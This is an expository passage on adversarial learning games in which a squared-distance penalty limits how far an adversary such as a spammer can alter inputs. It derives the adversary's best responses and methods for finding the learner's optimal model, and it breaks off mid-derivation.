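# Squared-distance penalties on the adversary in adversarial learning games

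## Why an adversary in a learning game needs a cost for changing data

An adversarial learning game is a mathematical model of machine learning against an opponent. One player, the learner, picks a predictive model, a rule that turns an input such as an email into a prediction such as "spam". The other player, the adversary, changes the inputs that the model will receive to get more favorable predictions. Researchers use these games to design spam filters, fraud detectors and intrusion detection systems that still work after opponents have adapted to them. Many of the games penalize the adversary for every change, and the penalty grows with the squared distance between the original input and the changed one.

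### One distribution for past and future

Machine learning usually rests on the assumption that one fixed but unknown probability distribution generates both the training records and the data the model meets after deployment. The learner cannot observe that distribution, so it minimises the average loss (a number for how wrong each prediction is) over the training records and relies on that average being similar on new data. Testing on held-out data still depends on this assumption. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK* that a good test score is evidence about performance in deployment only if the data there come from the same distribution.

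Spam filtering breaks the assumption because senders react to the filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports that naive Bayes filters, which treat each word as separate evidence, did well at first. Spammers then learned to insert words typical of legitimate mail and to break up giveaway words with punctuation, and they found new tricks when filters caught up. Evading a filter takes very little effort. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained a naive Bayes filter on a public spam dataset and then added a single word common in legitimate mail to the spam messages. Accuracy fell from 0.886 to 0.761. The share of spam that got through rose from 0.19 to 0.50 on average, with wide variation between runs. The error rate on legitimate mail did not change, because that mail was not altered.

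Data also drift for reasons unrelated to any model, and methods exist for tracking that drift. Dalvi and his co-authors argue that these methods do not solve the problem, because they let the data change over time but not as a function of the classifier. Spammers change their messages in response to the filter, so retraining on last month's spam produces a filter fitted to messages sent before spammers could respond to it.

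### The players, their losses and the order of play

Most later work builds on the game in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011). The learner chooses a weight vector w, and the model scores an input x by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. This score is written w·x, and in a spam filter a high score means spam. The adversary, called the data generator, represents all email senders together, including honest ones. Brückner's dissertation, *Prediction Games* (2012), defends this simplification by arguing that senders do not compete with one another. They all want their mail delivered, and a newsletter publisher loses something when its mail is blocked, just as a spammer does. Brückner also treats each round of the arms race as a separate game. Spammers rent networks of hijacked computers for one campaign and want it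 to be profitable, so he finds it implausible that they would accept losses now to learn something useful for later.

The learner's loss measures the gap between the prediction and the true label y, and the adversary's loss measures how far the prediction is from what the adversary wants. In the 2011 spam models, the adversary's loss rises with the spam score. In a later and simpler version, the least-squares game, every record has a target z, the prediction the adversary wants, and the adversary's loss is the squared gap between the prediction and z. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) and *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) both use this version.

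Each player's loss depends on what the other does, so "the best model" is undefined until the order of play is fixed. Brückner distinguishes three cases.

- The learner moves first and the adversary responds with full knowledge of the model. A security company that releases a filter at regular intervals is in this position, since spammers can study each release until the next one comes out.
- Both players move at once, neither knowing the other's choice. Brückner's example is a provider that filters outgoing mail: a sender who guesses wrong about the filter may lose the account before there is any chance to adjust.
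- The adversary moves first, and the learner sees the new inputs, though not their labels, before choosing a model. This case reduces to a known statistical problem, learning when the inputs have shifted.

When the learner moves first, the game leads to a Stackelberg equilibrium. The learner works out the adversary's best response to every possible model, then chooses the model that performs best after that response. The idea comes from economics. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that alter the data they are about, explains that a firm gains an advantage by setting its output before its rivals. If the adversary has several equally good responses, Brückner and Scheffer have the learner prepare for the most harmful one, whereas the general definition in Brückner's dissertation resolves the tie in the first mover's favour. With a squared-distance penalty and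 a convex (bowl-shaped) loss for the adversary, the best response in feature space is unique, so the two definitions agree.

If the players move simultaneously, the appropriate solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. This assumes that each player correctly anticipates the other's move, even without seeing it.

Both concepts require the learner to know what the adversary wants and how much it costs the adversary to change data. Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that the learner can know this in security, where opponents hide that information. Dalvi and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem in 2004, but argued that each side can usually make a rough guess.

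### What happens when changes are free

Suppose a spammer can see the filter and change emails without penalty. If the filter lets through even one legitimate message, the spammer can turn every spam message into a copy of it, and all the spam arrives. Blocking some legitimate mail then achieves nothing, so the learner can't do better than to let everything through or block everything, regardless of the messages' content. Which is better depends on how much of the mail is spam and how serious each kind of error is.

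Hiding the filter would not help, because a spammer who knows nothing about it can still copy legitimate messages at random. Spam and legitimate mail then have the same distribution, and no rule can tell them apart.

The same thing happens when the model predicts numbers instead of spam labels. Take two records with one feature each, the first with x = 1 and true label y = 1, and the second with x = 2 and true label y = 2. The model predicts w times x, and the adversary wants the prediction z = 3 for both records. On unchanged data, w = 1 makes both predictions exactly right, so the squared loss is 0. This is the naive model, which the learner trains as if nobody would change the data.

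If the adversary can change x without a penalty, it can make both predictions equal 3 for any non-zero w. When w = 1, it sets both inputs to 3, and when w = 2, it sets both to 1.5. The learner's loss is (3 − 1)² + (3 − 2)² = 5 in every such case. When w = 0, the model predicts 0 for any input, and the loss is 1² + 2² = 5, which matches the other losses only because of the numbers in this example. If the learner can add a constant to the prediction, its best choice is w = 0 with a constant of 1.5, which reduces the loss to 0.5 but still ignores x completely.

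Real spammers do not behave like this, because a spam message turned into a copy of somebody's meeting reminder sells nothing. The model of the adversary omits the reason for sending spam. Papernot and colleagues conclude more generally that a formal treatment can deal with manipulation tractably only if it includes the adversary's cost of modifying the data.

### Earlier ways to hold the adversary back

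Dalvi and colleagues assign a cost to changing each feature of a message from one value to another, and the cost of changing the message is the sum over the changed features. Their adversary finds the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message past the filter, and leaves the message unchanged if that cost exceeds the gain from getting through. The adversary cannot change innocent messages. For numerical features, Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, use a cost proportional to the size of the change, with a separate rate for each feature.

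Another line of work uses no penalty and instead confines each training record to a fixed region. Brückner and Scheffer describe one model in which every input may lie anywhere inside a box around its recorded value, and another that in effect uses ellipsoids instead of boxes. The learner then minimises the worst loss that any point in the region could cause. The adversary can move a record anywhere within its region without penalty but cannot move it outside. These are zero-sum games, in which the adversary gains whatever the learner loses.

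Brückner and Scheffer object to the zero-sum assumption. A fraudster who has phished account details wants to make money from them, while an email provider wants to catch nearly all spam and block almost no legitimate mail. These aims conflict, but neither is the exact negative of the other. A learner who prepares for an adversary bent on maximum damage may therefore lose accuracy by guarding against changes that no fraudster would bother to make. Brückner and Scheffer dropped the assumption in 2009 for players who move at the same time, and in 2011 for an adversary who has seen the model. Once the adversary has aims of their own, the cost of changing data fits naturally into their objective.

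### The penalty, from distributions to records

Brückner and Scheffer first define the cost between whole distributions. Let p be the distribution behind the training data and ṗ the distribution that the model will face later. The adversary turns p into ṗ and pays a transformation cost for doing so:

adversary's cost = expected adversary's loss under ṗ + Ω(p, ṗ)

The term Ω (omega) can take whatever form suits the application. In spam filtering, for example, it might forbid any change to legitimate mail, or penalize changes to spam according to how badly they garble the sales message.

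Nobody can calculate this cost, because ṗ lies in the future and even p is known only through a sample. So the authors move from distributions to records. They take the n training records, let the adversary shift each input xᵢ to a new position x̂ᵢ while its label stays fixed, and charge the average of half the squared distance:

Ω̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ ½‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared differences over all features, and the half only simplifies the derivatives. The distance is between the features that the model uses, which may not be the raw text. In the 2011 experiments, each email is a list with one entry per vocabulary word, which is 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 otherwise. The squared distance between two such lists is the number of words that occur in one email but not the other, so the penalty is proportional to the number of words the adversary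 adds or removes.

The shifted sample is hypothetical. It shows how the records already on file would look if the change that carries p to ṗ had happened to them. The learner trains on these records because their labels are known. Brückner and Scheffer warn that the sample "must not be mistaken for test data", which arrive later, drawn from ṗ, after both players have moved. Brückner considered modelling the future distribution directly but decided against it, because it would make the game far more complicated and because models of that type tend to classify less well. The learner therefore trains on a stand-in built from a finite sample, so its objective keeps its own penalty on the size of w to discourage models that fit the stand-in too closely.

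Some later papers are less clear on this point. The equations of Wei and colleagues have the same structure as those of 2011, in which the adversary chooses the changes after seeing w, and the learner chooses w in anticipation of them. But they describe the adversary as manipulating training data, which sounds like poisoning, an attack that corrupts the records a model learns from.

### The weight and its different names

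A multiplier on the squared distance, the penalty weight, sets how expensive changes are. For one record in the least-squares game, the adversary minimises

(w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖²

where γ (gamma) is the weight. A large γ makes changes expensive, and γ = 0 brings back the free-for-all. Wang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both write the weight in this way. Brückner and Scheffer multiply their average Ω̂ by a number ρ₊₁, so the half inside Ω̂ has to go into the conversion. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, who simulate loan applicants adjusting their features to a bank's model, put the weight in a denominator. Their ε measures how cheap changes are, and it therefore runs in the opposite direction.

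| Source | Price of moving one record | γ in the source's symbols | Setting equal to γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues; Wei and colleagues | γ‖x̂ − x‖² | γ | γ = 1 |
| Brückner and Scheffer, all records counting equally | (ρ₊₁/2)‖x̂ − x‖² | ρ₊₁/2 | ρ₊₁ = 2 |
| Perdomo and colleagues | (1/(2ε))‖x̂ − x‖² | 1/(2ε) | ε = 0.5 |

The 2011 conversion holds when every record has the same importance to the adversary, 1/n, as in that paper's experiments. If record i has importance cᵢ instead, its γ is ρ₊₁/(2ncᵢ), so the penalty is in effect weaker for the records the adversary cares about most. Perdomo and colleagues instead use γ for a property of the learner's loss, and Wei and colleagues use ρ for a setting of their solving algorithm. Even when γ is the penalty weight in two papers, the same value can restrain their adversaries to different degrees, because its effect depends on the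 adversary's loss and on the units of the features.

Adding a squared-distance penalty changes the result of the two-record example. Let γ = 1 and keep the naive model w = 1. If the adversary leaves the record at x = 1 unchanged, its loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. Moving the record to 3 removes that loss but adds a penalty of 2² = 4, so the total is the same. Moving it to 2 gives the minimum total of 2, with 1 from the remaining gap and 1 from the penalty. The adversary moves the record at x = 2 to 2.5 for the same reason. The predictions are now 2 and 2.5 instead of 3 and 3, and the learner's loss falls from 5 to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. At γ = 100, moving the first record from 1 to 2 would give the adversary a total of 101, compared with 4 for leaving it unchanged, and both records would remain almost exactly where they started.

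## How to compute the adversary's best response

In the two-record example, comparing a few totals was enough to find the adversary's moves. For any linear model with any number of features, calculus gives the best response. With a squared loss it is an explicit formula, and with most other losses it comes from an equation with one unknown per record.

### Every record moves along w

Fix the weight vector w and take one record x. Let ℓ(s) be the adversary's loss when the model gives the record a score of s. The adversary chooses the changed input x̂ to minimise

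ℓ(w·x̂) + γ‖x̂ − x‖²

The adversary's total over the dataset is a sum of one such term per record, and no term depends on another record's input, so the adversary can choose each record's input separately.

At the minimum, a tiny change in any feature leaves the total unchanged, which means that the gradient (the list of slopes, one per feature) is zero. The gradient has two parts. Changing feature j moves the score at the rate wⱼ, and the score moves the loss at the rate ℓ′(w·x̂), so the loss contributes ℓ′(w·x̂) times w. The penalty contributes 2γ(x̂ − x). Setting the sum to zero and solving for x̂ gives

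x̂ = x − (ℓ′(w·x̂) / 2γ) · w

Every record therefore moves along w, forwards if a higher score lowers the adversary's loss and backwards if a lower score does. If the model gives one feature a weight of 2 and another a weight of 1, the adversary changes the first by twice as much as the second, and it leaves alone any feature with a weight of 0. The same conclusion follows from splitting any move into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds to the distance without changing the score, so the adversary leaves it out.

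The formula still has x̂ on both sides, because the slope ℓ′ depends on the score after the move. Taking the product of both sides with w leaves an equation for that new score s alone:

s = w·x − ℓ′(s) · ‖w‖² / 2γ

One email collection in Brückner and Scheffer's experiments has 541,713 features, but computing the adversary's response to a given model still requires finding only one number per email. Substituting that number into the previous formula gives the changes to all of the email's features.

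### Why there is exactly one best response

If ℓ is convex, at most one input can minimize the total. Suppose two different inputs, a and b, tied for the lowest total. At the midpoint between them, ℓ is at most the average of its values at a and b, and the squared distance is exactly ¼‖a − b‖² below the average of its values there. The midpoint's total would then be at least (γ/4)‖a − b‖² below the supposed minimum, which is impossible.

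The adversary's objective must also have a minimum. A squared-distance penalty guarantees one when the loss is convex, because a convex loss always stays above some straight line and the squared distance eventually outgrows any straight line. A penalty proportional to plain distance doesn't guarantee a minimum. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020) shows that, with such a penalty and a linear gain, agents don't move if the penalty per unit of distance is above a critical value and move without limit if it is below.

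To see how the response varies with the model, rearrange the equation for the new score:

s + ℓ′(s) · ‖w‖² / 2γ = w·x

The slope of a convex loss never decreases, so the left side rises by at least 1 for every unit increase in s. A small change in w therefore changes the solution s only slightly, and if ℓ has a continuous second derivative, s is differentiable in w. Because the left side always rises with s, bisection can solve the equation by repeatedly halving an interval known to contain the answer. If the left side at a guess is within 0.001 of w·x, the guess is within 0.001 of the correct score.

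Brückner and Scheffer relied on this property to make their game solvable in practice. They explain that restricting where the adversary may put its inputs generally destroys differentiability in w, which standard solvers need. Their method therefore lets the adversary move inputs anywhere in feature space and uses only the penalty to limit how far it moves them.

If the adversary maximises the learner's squared error, its loss is not convex, and the midpoint argument fails unless the penalty is strong enough to compensate. The argument also needs the distance to be strongly convex. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rules out measures such as cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and is common for text.

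### Squared loss: the adversary has a target

In the least-squares game the loss is (s − z)², with slope 2(s − z). Let α = ‖w‖²/γ. The equation for the new score becomes s = w·x + α(z − s), which rearranges to

s = (w·x + αz) / (1 + α)

The new prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction w·x, which the model would have made on the unchanged input, and the adversary's target z. If α = 1 it lies halfway between them. If α = 9, nine tenths of the weight is on the target. Substituting s back gives the move itself:

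x̂ − x = (z − w·x) · w / (γ + ‖w‖²)

With model weights w = (2, 1), a penalty weight of γ = 5, and a record x = (1, 1), the prediction before the adversary acts is 3. If the target is 0, the adversary moves the record by −3 · (2, 1)/10 = (−0.6, −0.3), to (0.4, 0.7). The new prediction is 1.5, halfway to the target, because ‖w‖² = γ = 5, so α = 1.

Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh introduced this form of the game in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*. They pointed out that the average moves closer to the adversary's targets as the model's weights grow, because each unit of movement then shifts the prediction further. A larger γ slows this drift.

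The length of the adversary's move is the gap |z − w·x| times ‖w‖/(γ + ‖w‖²), so larger weights do not always mean larger moves. The move is short when ‖w‖ is tiny, because changing the inputs barely affects the prediction, and also when ‖w‖ is huge, because a slight change is enough to reach the target. For a fixed gap, the longest move any linear model can cause is the gap divided by 2√γ, which occurs at ‖w‖ = √γ. A cruder argument gives a bound twice as large. Moving can reduce the adversary's loss by at most the squared gap, so the adversary will never accept a penalty γ‖x̂ − x‖² larger than that, which limits the move to the gap divided by √γ.

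The adversary's move is at its longest in the two-record example. With w = 1 and γ = 1, α is 1, so the adversary moved the inputs only halfway to the target of 3, to 2 and 2.5, and the learner's squared error was 1.25. For this model and these records, the error at any penalty weight is 5/(1 + γ)². It is 5 at γ = 0, where changes are unpenalized, 3.2 at γ = 0.25, and 0.2 at γ = 4.

Research papers usually write the response for all records at once. Wang and colleagues put the original inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector z, and arrive at

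X* = (zwᵀ + γX)(wwᵀ + γI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. This looks expensive, since the matrix to invert has as many rows and columns as there are features. But wwᵀ acts only along the direction w, and a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, reduces the inversion to a division by γ + ‖w‖². The new predictions are then X*w = (Xw + αz)/(1 + α), the same average as before. The symbol α needs some care when comparing papers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, and Wei and colleagues define it as ‖w‖²/γ, while Bishop and her or his co-authors use the same letter for ‖w‖² alone.

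Bishop and colleagues tested their method on medical insurance data, in a scenario where customers misreport their details to get a lower quote. Each customer has a target quote, and the squared loss penalises a quote below the target as much as one equally far above it. Under this loss, a customer whose honest details already produce a quote below the target would accept the penalty for altering them in order to raise the quote, which no real customer would do. The squared loss suits an adversary who wants a particular number, but it describes one who wants a low number only as long as predictions stay above the target.

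### Linear and logistic loss: the adversary wants a low score

A spammer has no target score and just wants the score to be low. The simplest loss of that kind is the score itself, ℓ(s) = s. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so the equation disappears and

x̂ = x − w / 2γ

Every record shifts by the same vector, and every score falls by ‖w‖²/(2γ). *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) contains the same calculation for people who want a high score, with a plus sign in place of the minus. It also shows that if the learner changes w, the inputs move by 1/(2γ) times that change, so doubling γ halves the response.

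A uniform shift is an implausible model of how spammers change their email. The adversary moves email that already gets through the filter as far as email that the filter blocks. It also moves legitimate email as far as spam, because the adversary in the 2011 game represents honest senders too. A learner who can add a constant to the score could undo the whole attack by adding ‖w‖²/2γ.

Brückner and Scheffer's logistic loss, ℓ(s) = log(1 + eˢ), corrects this. It is close to zero for very low scores and close to s for high ones. Its slope is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises from 0 to 1 as the score increases, so the response is

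x̂ = x − w / (2γ(1 + e⁻ˢ)), where s = w·x̂

This equation can't be solved for s algebraically, so the adversary has to find s numerically. The search is short because s must lie between w·x − ‖w‖²/2γ and w·x. Since the slope of the loss never reaches 1, the move is always shorter than ‖w‖/2γ, the distance every record moves under the linear loss.

The table compares the two losses for a model with one feature, w = 1 and γ = 1.

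| Score before the move | After the move, linear loss | After the move, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.5 | −2.06 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.51 |

High-scoring records move almost as far under the logistic loss as under the linear one. The record at −2 hardly moves because the filter already lets it through, so its sender has little more to gain.

The same pattern appears in Brückner and Scheffer's experiments with real email. They counted how many words the adversary added to and deleted from each message under the logistic loss. At their lowest setting, equivalent to γ = 2, the adversary added 14.6 words to the average spam message and deleted 17.6. It added only 1.4 words to the average legitimate message and deleted 1.6, although the penalty was the same for both kinds of mail. At γ = 512, it added 0.8 words to the average spam message and deleted 0.9,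 and it did not change legitimate mail.

The paper describes the number of edits as inversely proportional to the penalty, but when the penalty weight rose by a factor of 256, the edits to spam fell by a factor of only about 19. The formula predicts inverse proportion only if w and the slope stay the same. In the experiment, the learner chose a new w for each penalty weight, and it benefits less from keeping its weights small when the penalty on changes is large.

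### A yes-or-no decision: only records near the boundary move

The adversary often cares only about the decision. For example, a loan applicant wants approval, and a score just above the threshold is as good as one far above it. Strategic classification, which studies people who adjust their features to get a favourable decision, usually starts from this case.

Suppose the decision is favourable when w·x reaches a threshold t, and a favourable decision is worth b to the adversary. Setting the gradient to zero is no help, because the gain is flat on both sides of the threshold and jumps at it. But the adversary has only two options worth comparing. It can leave the record unchanged, or it can move it to the nearest point with a favourable decision, since going further costs more and brings nothing. The nearest such point lies along w, at a distance of

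D = (t − w·x) / ‖w‖

Moving a record a distance D to the decision boundary incurs a penalty of γD². The adversary makes the move if this penalty is less than the benefit b, that is, if D is less than √(b/γ). The best response is then x̂ = x + (t − w·x) · w/‖w‖², which puts the record exactly on the boundary. The adversary doesn't move records that are further away or already have a favourable decision.

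In the two-record example, suppose the adversary wants a prediction of at least 3 and gains b = 2 for each record that reaches it. With w = 1 and γ = 1, the adversary will move a record by at most √2, about 1.41. It moves the record at 2 to exactly 3, gaining 2 for a penalty of 1. It leaves the record at 1 unchanged because moving it to 3 would incur a penalty of 4. If b rises from just under 4 to just over 4, the adversary switches from leaving that record at 1 to moving it all the way to 3, a jump that never occurs with a convex loss.

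Doubling both w and t leaves every decision, and therefore the response, unchanged, whereas doubling w under a squared loss lets the adversary shift the score by the same amount with less movement. This is why *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) can set ‖w‖ = 1 without losing generality. It then describes the response with one number, the maximum distance from the boundary at which people still move, which corresponds to √(b/γ). In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) give each feature its own penalty per squared unit of change. The people who move still form a band along the boundary, but they change features with lower penalties more than the weights alone would suggest.

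Papers differ on whether a person moves when the cost exactly equals the gain. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) assumes that the person stays, while *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that the person moves. The choice affects only records at a distance of exactly √(b/γ), so it rarely matters in data, but proofs have to specify it.

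The prediction that people stop exactly at the boundary is a more serious problem. If lenders approve everyone above a certain credit score, many applicants should have exactly that score, and a band just below it should be empty. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) argues that observed credit scores do not fit this pattern. Varying the penalty from person to person does not fix the mismatch. Letting people optimise only approximately removes the pile-up at the threshold but not the gap below it, because nobody in such a model makes a change that leaves them short of the threshold.

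Real people fall short of the best response partly because they misjudge the model. In a user study, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one, and that these errors grew with the number of features and the imbalance between their weights. Someone who misjudges w moves in the wrong direction and may stop before the boundary or go past it. The exact formula is more plausible for spammers who can send test messages to a filter, because they find out whether a change has worked.

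### Models that are not linear in the input

All four responses assume that the score is a weighted sum of the features that the adversary changes. If the model is nonlinear and the penalty still applies to the raw input, the gradient of the score varies with the input, and the best response generally has no formula. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) contrasts this with the linear case and computes the response with a separate search routine, which the learner has to call during training.

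Replacing the model with a linear approximation at the record's current position takes less computation. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) assumes that people do this because a complex model is too hard for them to work out. The gain is then linear, and each person moves along the local slope of the score, adjusted for how hard each feature is to change. The paper compares this response with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 for 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings, including hiring and loan applications. The language models were not given the scoring rule. On average, their advice raised scores about as much as the formula did, and sometimes more, but it spread effort more evenly across features and varied more from person to person. The formula may therefore predict average changes in a population reasonably well and still be wrong about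 individuals.

Brückner and Scheffer took another route and moved the penalty to the place where the model is linear. Their model first converts an input x into a list of features φ(x), by any rule, and then computes the score w·φ(x). The penalty applies to the squared distance between φ(x̂) and φ(x). Since both the score and the distance depend only on the features, the earlier derivation carries over unchanged, and their Theorem 1 gives the response as

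φ(x̂) = φ(x) + τw, with τ = −ℓ′(s) / 2γ

The new score is w·φ(x) + τ‖w‖². This score is all the learner needs from the adversary, and the learner can compute it without a list of features. Many models define their features implicitly through a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The learner can compute both w·φ(x) and ‖w‖² from similarities between training records, and these two values are enough to find τ.

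Turning the new features back into an email is harder. The theorem assumes that every point in feature space belongs to at least one real input. Several inputs may share the same point, so the adversary's best response is unique in feature space but may correspond to several messages. This doesn't affect the learner's calculation, because the model's score depends only on the features. Recovering any of the messages requires the inverse of φ, which may be unavailable when a kernel defines the features. Brückner and Scheffer don't consider this a limitation, since they need only the filter, but it is one for anyone who wants to check whether a spammer could send the predicted attack.

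The assumption that the adversary can reach every point in a continuous feature space is doubtful for word data, because a list that records only whether each word occurs can take finitely many values. The formula may return 0.4 for the word "invoice", when only 0 or 1 is possible. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, avoid the feature map and let the adversary choose the parameters of a distribution from which it draws its messages. This adversary works with words, but the model loses both convexity and the guarantee of a single best response.

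The adversary's best response can also fail to be unique when the penalty ignores some directions in the model's input. In a spam experiment in *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026), the filter uses up to 3,000 word features, but the penalty measures distance only along the 100 directions in which the training emails vary most. The sender incurs no penalty for changes at right angles to all 100 directions. Several messages can then be equally good for the sender but differ in how much they harm the filter, and the learner trains against the one that is worst for the filter.

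## How to find the learner's best model when the learner moves first

When the learner moves first, it has to judge every w by its loss after the adversary's best response, so it must solve one minimisation with another inside it, called a bilevel program. Brückner and Scheffer point out that bilevel programs are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, so nobody expects a fast method that works for all of them. The squared-distance penalty lets the learner remove the inner problem. If both players also have squared losses, the learner can quickly find a model that is guaranteed to be the best.

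### From two levels to one

Brückner and Scheffer put the new score, w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², into the learner's objective and turn the equation for τᵢ into a constraint:

minimise over w and τ₁, …, τₙ: (1/n) · Σᵢ L(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (β/2)‖w‖²

subject to τᵢ = −ℓ′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²) / 2γ for every record i

Here L is the learner's loss, ℓ is the adversary's loss, and β is the weight of the learner's own penalty on large w. In the email experiments, the learner trained on 400 emails at a time, so the program has 400 values of τ. The best w is a weighted sum of the training emails, so the learner can also describe w with 400 coordinates rather than one per vocabulary word. Brückner and Scheffer also solved the program with the original features and with a kernel. All three versions have the same solution, and the one with 400 coordinates was generally the fastest.

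The one-level program is usually not convex, even with the simplest adversary, whose loss is the score itself. Every τᵢ is then −1/2γ, and the new score is w·xᵢ − ‖w‖²/2γ. If a legitimate email contains no word from the vocabulary, all its features are 0 and its new score is −‖w‖²/2γ. The learner's loss on legitimate mail increases with the score, so its loss on this email peaks at w = 0 and falls in every direction, which is impossible for a convex function. With other adversary losses, τᵢ also varies with w, and the constraints become nonlinear too.

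Sequential quadratic programming is a standard method for smooth problems of this kind. At the current values of w and τ, the solver approximates the problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It solves the approximation, uses the solution to choose its next point, and repeats. Brückner and Scheffer prove that the method can reach a point satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions if the learner's loss has two continuous derivatives and the adversary's convex loss has three. At a KKT point, no small step that respects the constraints lowers the objective at a first-order rate. A local minimum normally meets these conditions, but a saddle point can too, and the conditions don't measure how much better the best model would be.

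### A linear adversary loss gives uneven margins

An ordinary support vector machine looks for small weights that give every spam email a score of at least 1 and every legitimate email a score of at most −1. Its loss, the hinge loss, grows in proportion to any shortfall. Now let the adversary have the linear loss ℓ(s) = s, which lowers every score by the same amount:

κ = ‖w‖² / 2γ

The learner needs spam to score at least 1 and legitimate mail at most −1 after the adversary moves. The move lowers each score by κ, so the scores before it must be at least 1 + κ for spam and at most −1 + κ for legitimate mail. If κ = 0.5, these thresholds are 1.5 and −0.5. Spam needs a wider margin because the adversary moves it towards the boundary, and legitimate mail can have a narrower one because the adversary moves it away.

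Brückner and Scheffer recognised these constraints as those of the support vector machine with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor had published in 2003 and applied to Chinese documents. The user of that method chooses κ directly, whereas in the game κ is determined by γ and the size of the weights, though every κ of 0 or more has a matching game. If the adversary cares about some records more than others, each record has its own κ. As γ grows without limit, κ shrinks to 0 and the learner's problem becomes that of the ordinary support vector machine.

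The hinge loss has a kink, so the guarantee for sequential quadratic programming does not cover this version. Brückner and Scheffer gave the learner a logistic loss instead in their experiments. Of their game models, the linear adversary took the least computation to train against, since τ is constant and the solver does not have to find it.

### Two minima in the two-record example

In the least-squares game, the new predictions are a weighted average of the honest predictions and the adversary's targets. Substituting them into the learner's squared error leaves a problem in w alone:

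E(w) = ‖(αz + Xw)/(1 + α) − y‖², with α = ‖w‖²/γ

Because α contains w², this is a ratio of polynomials, and Bishop and colleagues call it a fractional program. It has no constraints, but it can have more than one valley. In the running example, the inputs are 1 and 2, the true labels are also 1 and 2, and both targets are 3. With γ = 0.1, the error is

E(w) = [(20w² + w − 1)² + (10w² + 2w − 2)²] / (1 + 10w²)²

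| w | Learner's error | Position on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| −0.37 | 0.668 | local minimum |
| −0.03 | 5.14 | peak between the minima |
| 0 | 5 | model that ignores x |
| 0.27 | 0.356 | global minimum |
| 1 | 4.13 | naive model |
| 4.5 | 5.09 | second peak |

At w = 0.27, the adversary raises the predictions to 1.42 and 1.58, so the model still ranks the two records correctly. At w = −0.37, the predictions are −0.37 and −0.74 before the adversary acts and 1.58 and 1.42 afterward, so the record with the larger label has the smaller prediction. The learner accepts this model only because every nearby model is worse.

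A solver that moves downhill from w = −0.1 stops at −0.37, where the error is almost twice the lowest possible. From any starting point above about 4.5, the error falls as w increases, so the solver keeps increasing w without limit and the error approaches 5. Starting from the naive model happens to work here, but with thousands of features nobody can plot the curve to check. When Bishop and colleagues ran a local solver on medical insurance data, its error jumped erratically at the higher values of γ, while their global method's error was stable.

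### Bisection over semidefinite programs

Bishop and colleagues found the global minimum by guessing its value. Let q be a guess at the lowest achievable error. Some model has an error below q if there is a w for which

‖αz + Xw − (1 + α)y‖² < q(1 + α)²

The fraction is gone, and both sides are quadratic if we treat α as a separate unknown, linked to w by the single equation ‖w‖² = γα. Let F(q) be the smallest possible value of the left side minus the right side. A 1967 theorem by Dinkelbach implies that F(q) is 0 exactly when q is the lowest achievable error. The guess q is too low if F(q) is positive and too high if it is negative.

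The algorithm starts with the interval from 0 to ‖y‖², where ‖y‖² is the error of the model w = 0, and repeatedly halves it. It needs at most log₂(2‖y‖²/ε) halvings, rounded up, to find the lowest error to within ε. In the running example ‖y‖² is 5, so 14 halvings give an accuracy of 0.001.

Computing F(q) is itself a non-convex problem, because the equation ‖w‖² = γα describes a curved surface. The S-lemma removes this difficulty. If a quadratic function f is never negative where another quadratic function h equals 0, then, under mild conditions on h, there is a number λ for which f + λh is never negative anywhere. This replaces a condition on the curved surface with a condition on the whole space, which is simple to check because a quadratic function is never negative if a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

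Finding the best numbers subject to such a condition on a matrix is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose global optimum standard solvers can find. Each halving requires solving one semidefinite program, with a matrix of n + 2 rows for n features, and the solver's work per step grows with n³. When Wang and colleagues tested the method in 2021, it needed about 30 semidefinite programs for each dataset. They also noted that the convergence proof relies on exact solutions, which no numerical solver returns, and that nobody knew how the small errors would accumulate.

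### One program instead of thirty

The 2021 paper does away with the guessing by treating the error level as an unknown, μ. Its single semidefinite program looks for the largest μ for which some λ satisfies

‖αz + Xw − (1 + α)y‖² − μ(1 + α)² + λ(‖w‖²/γ − α) ≥ 0 for all w and α

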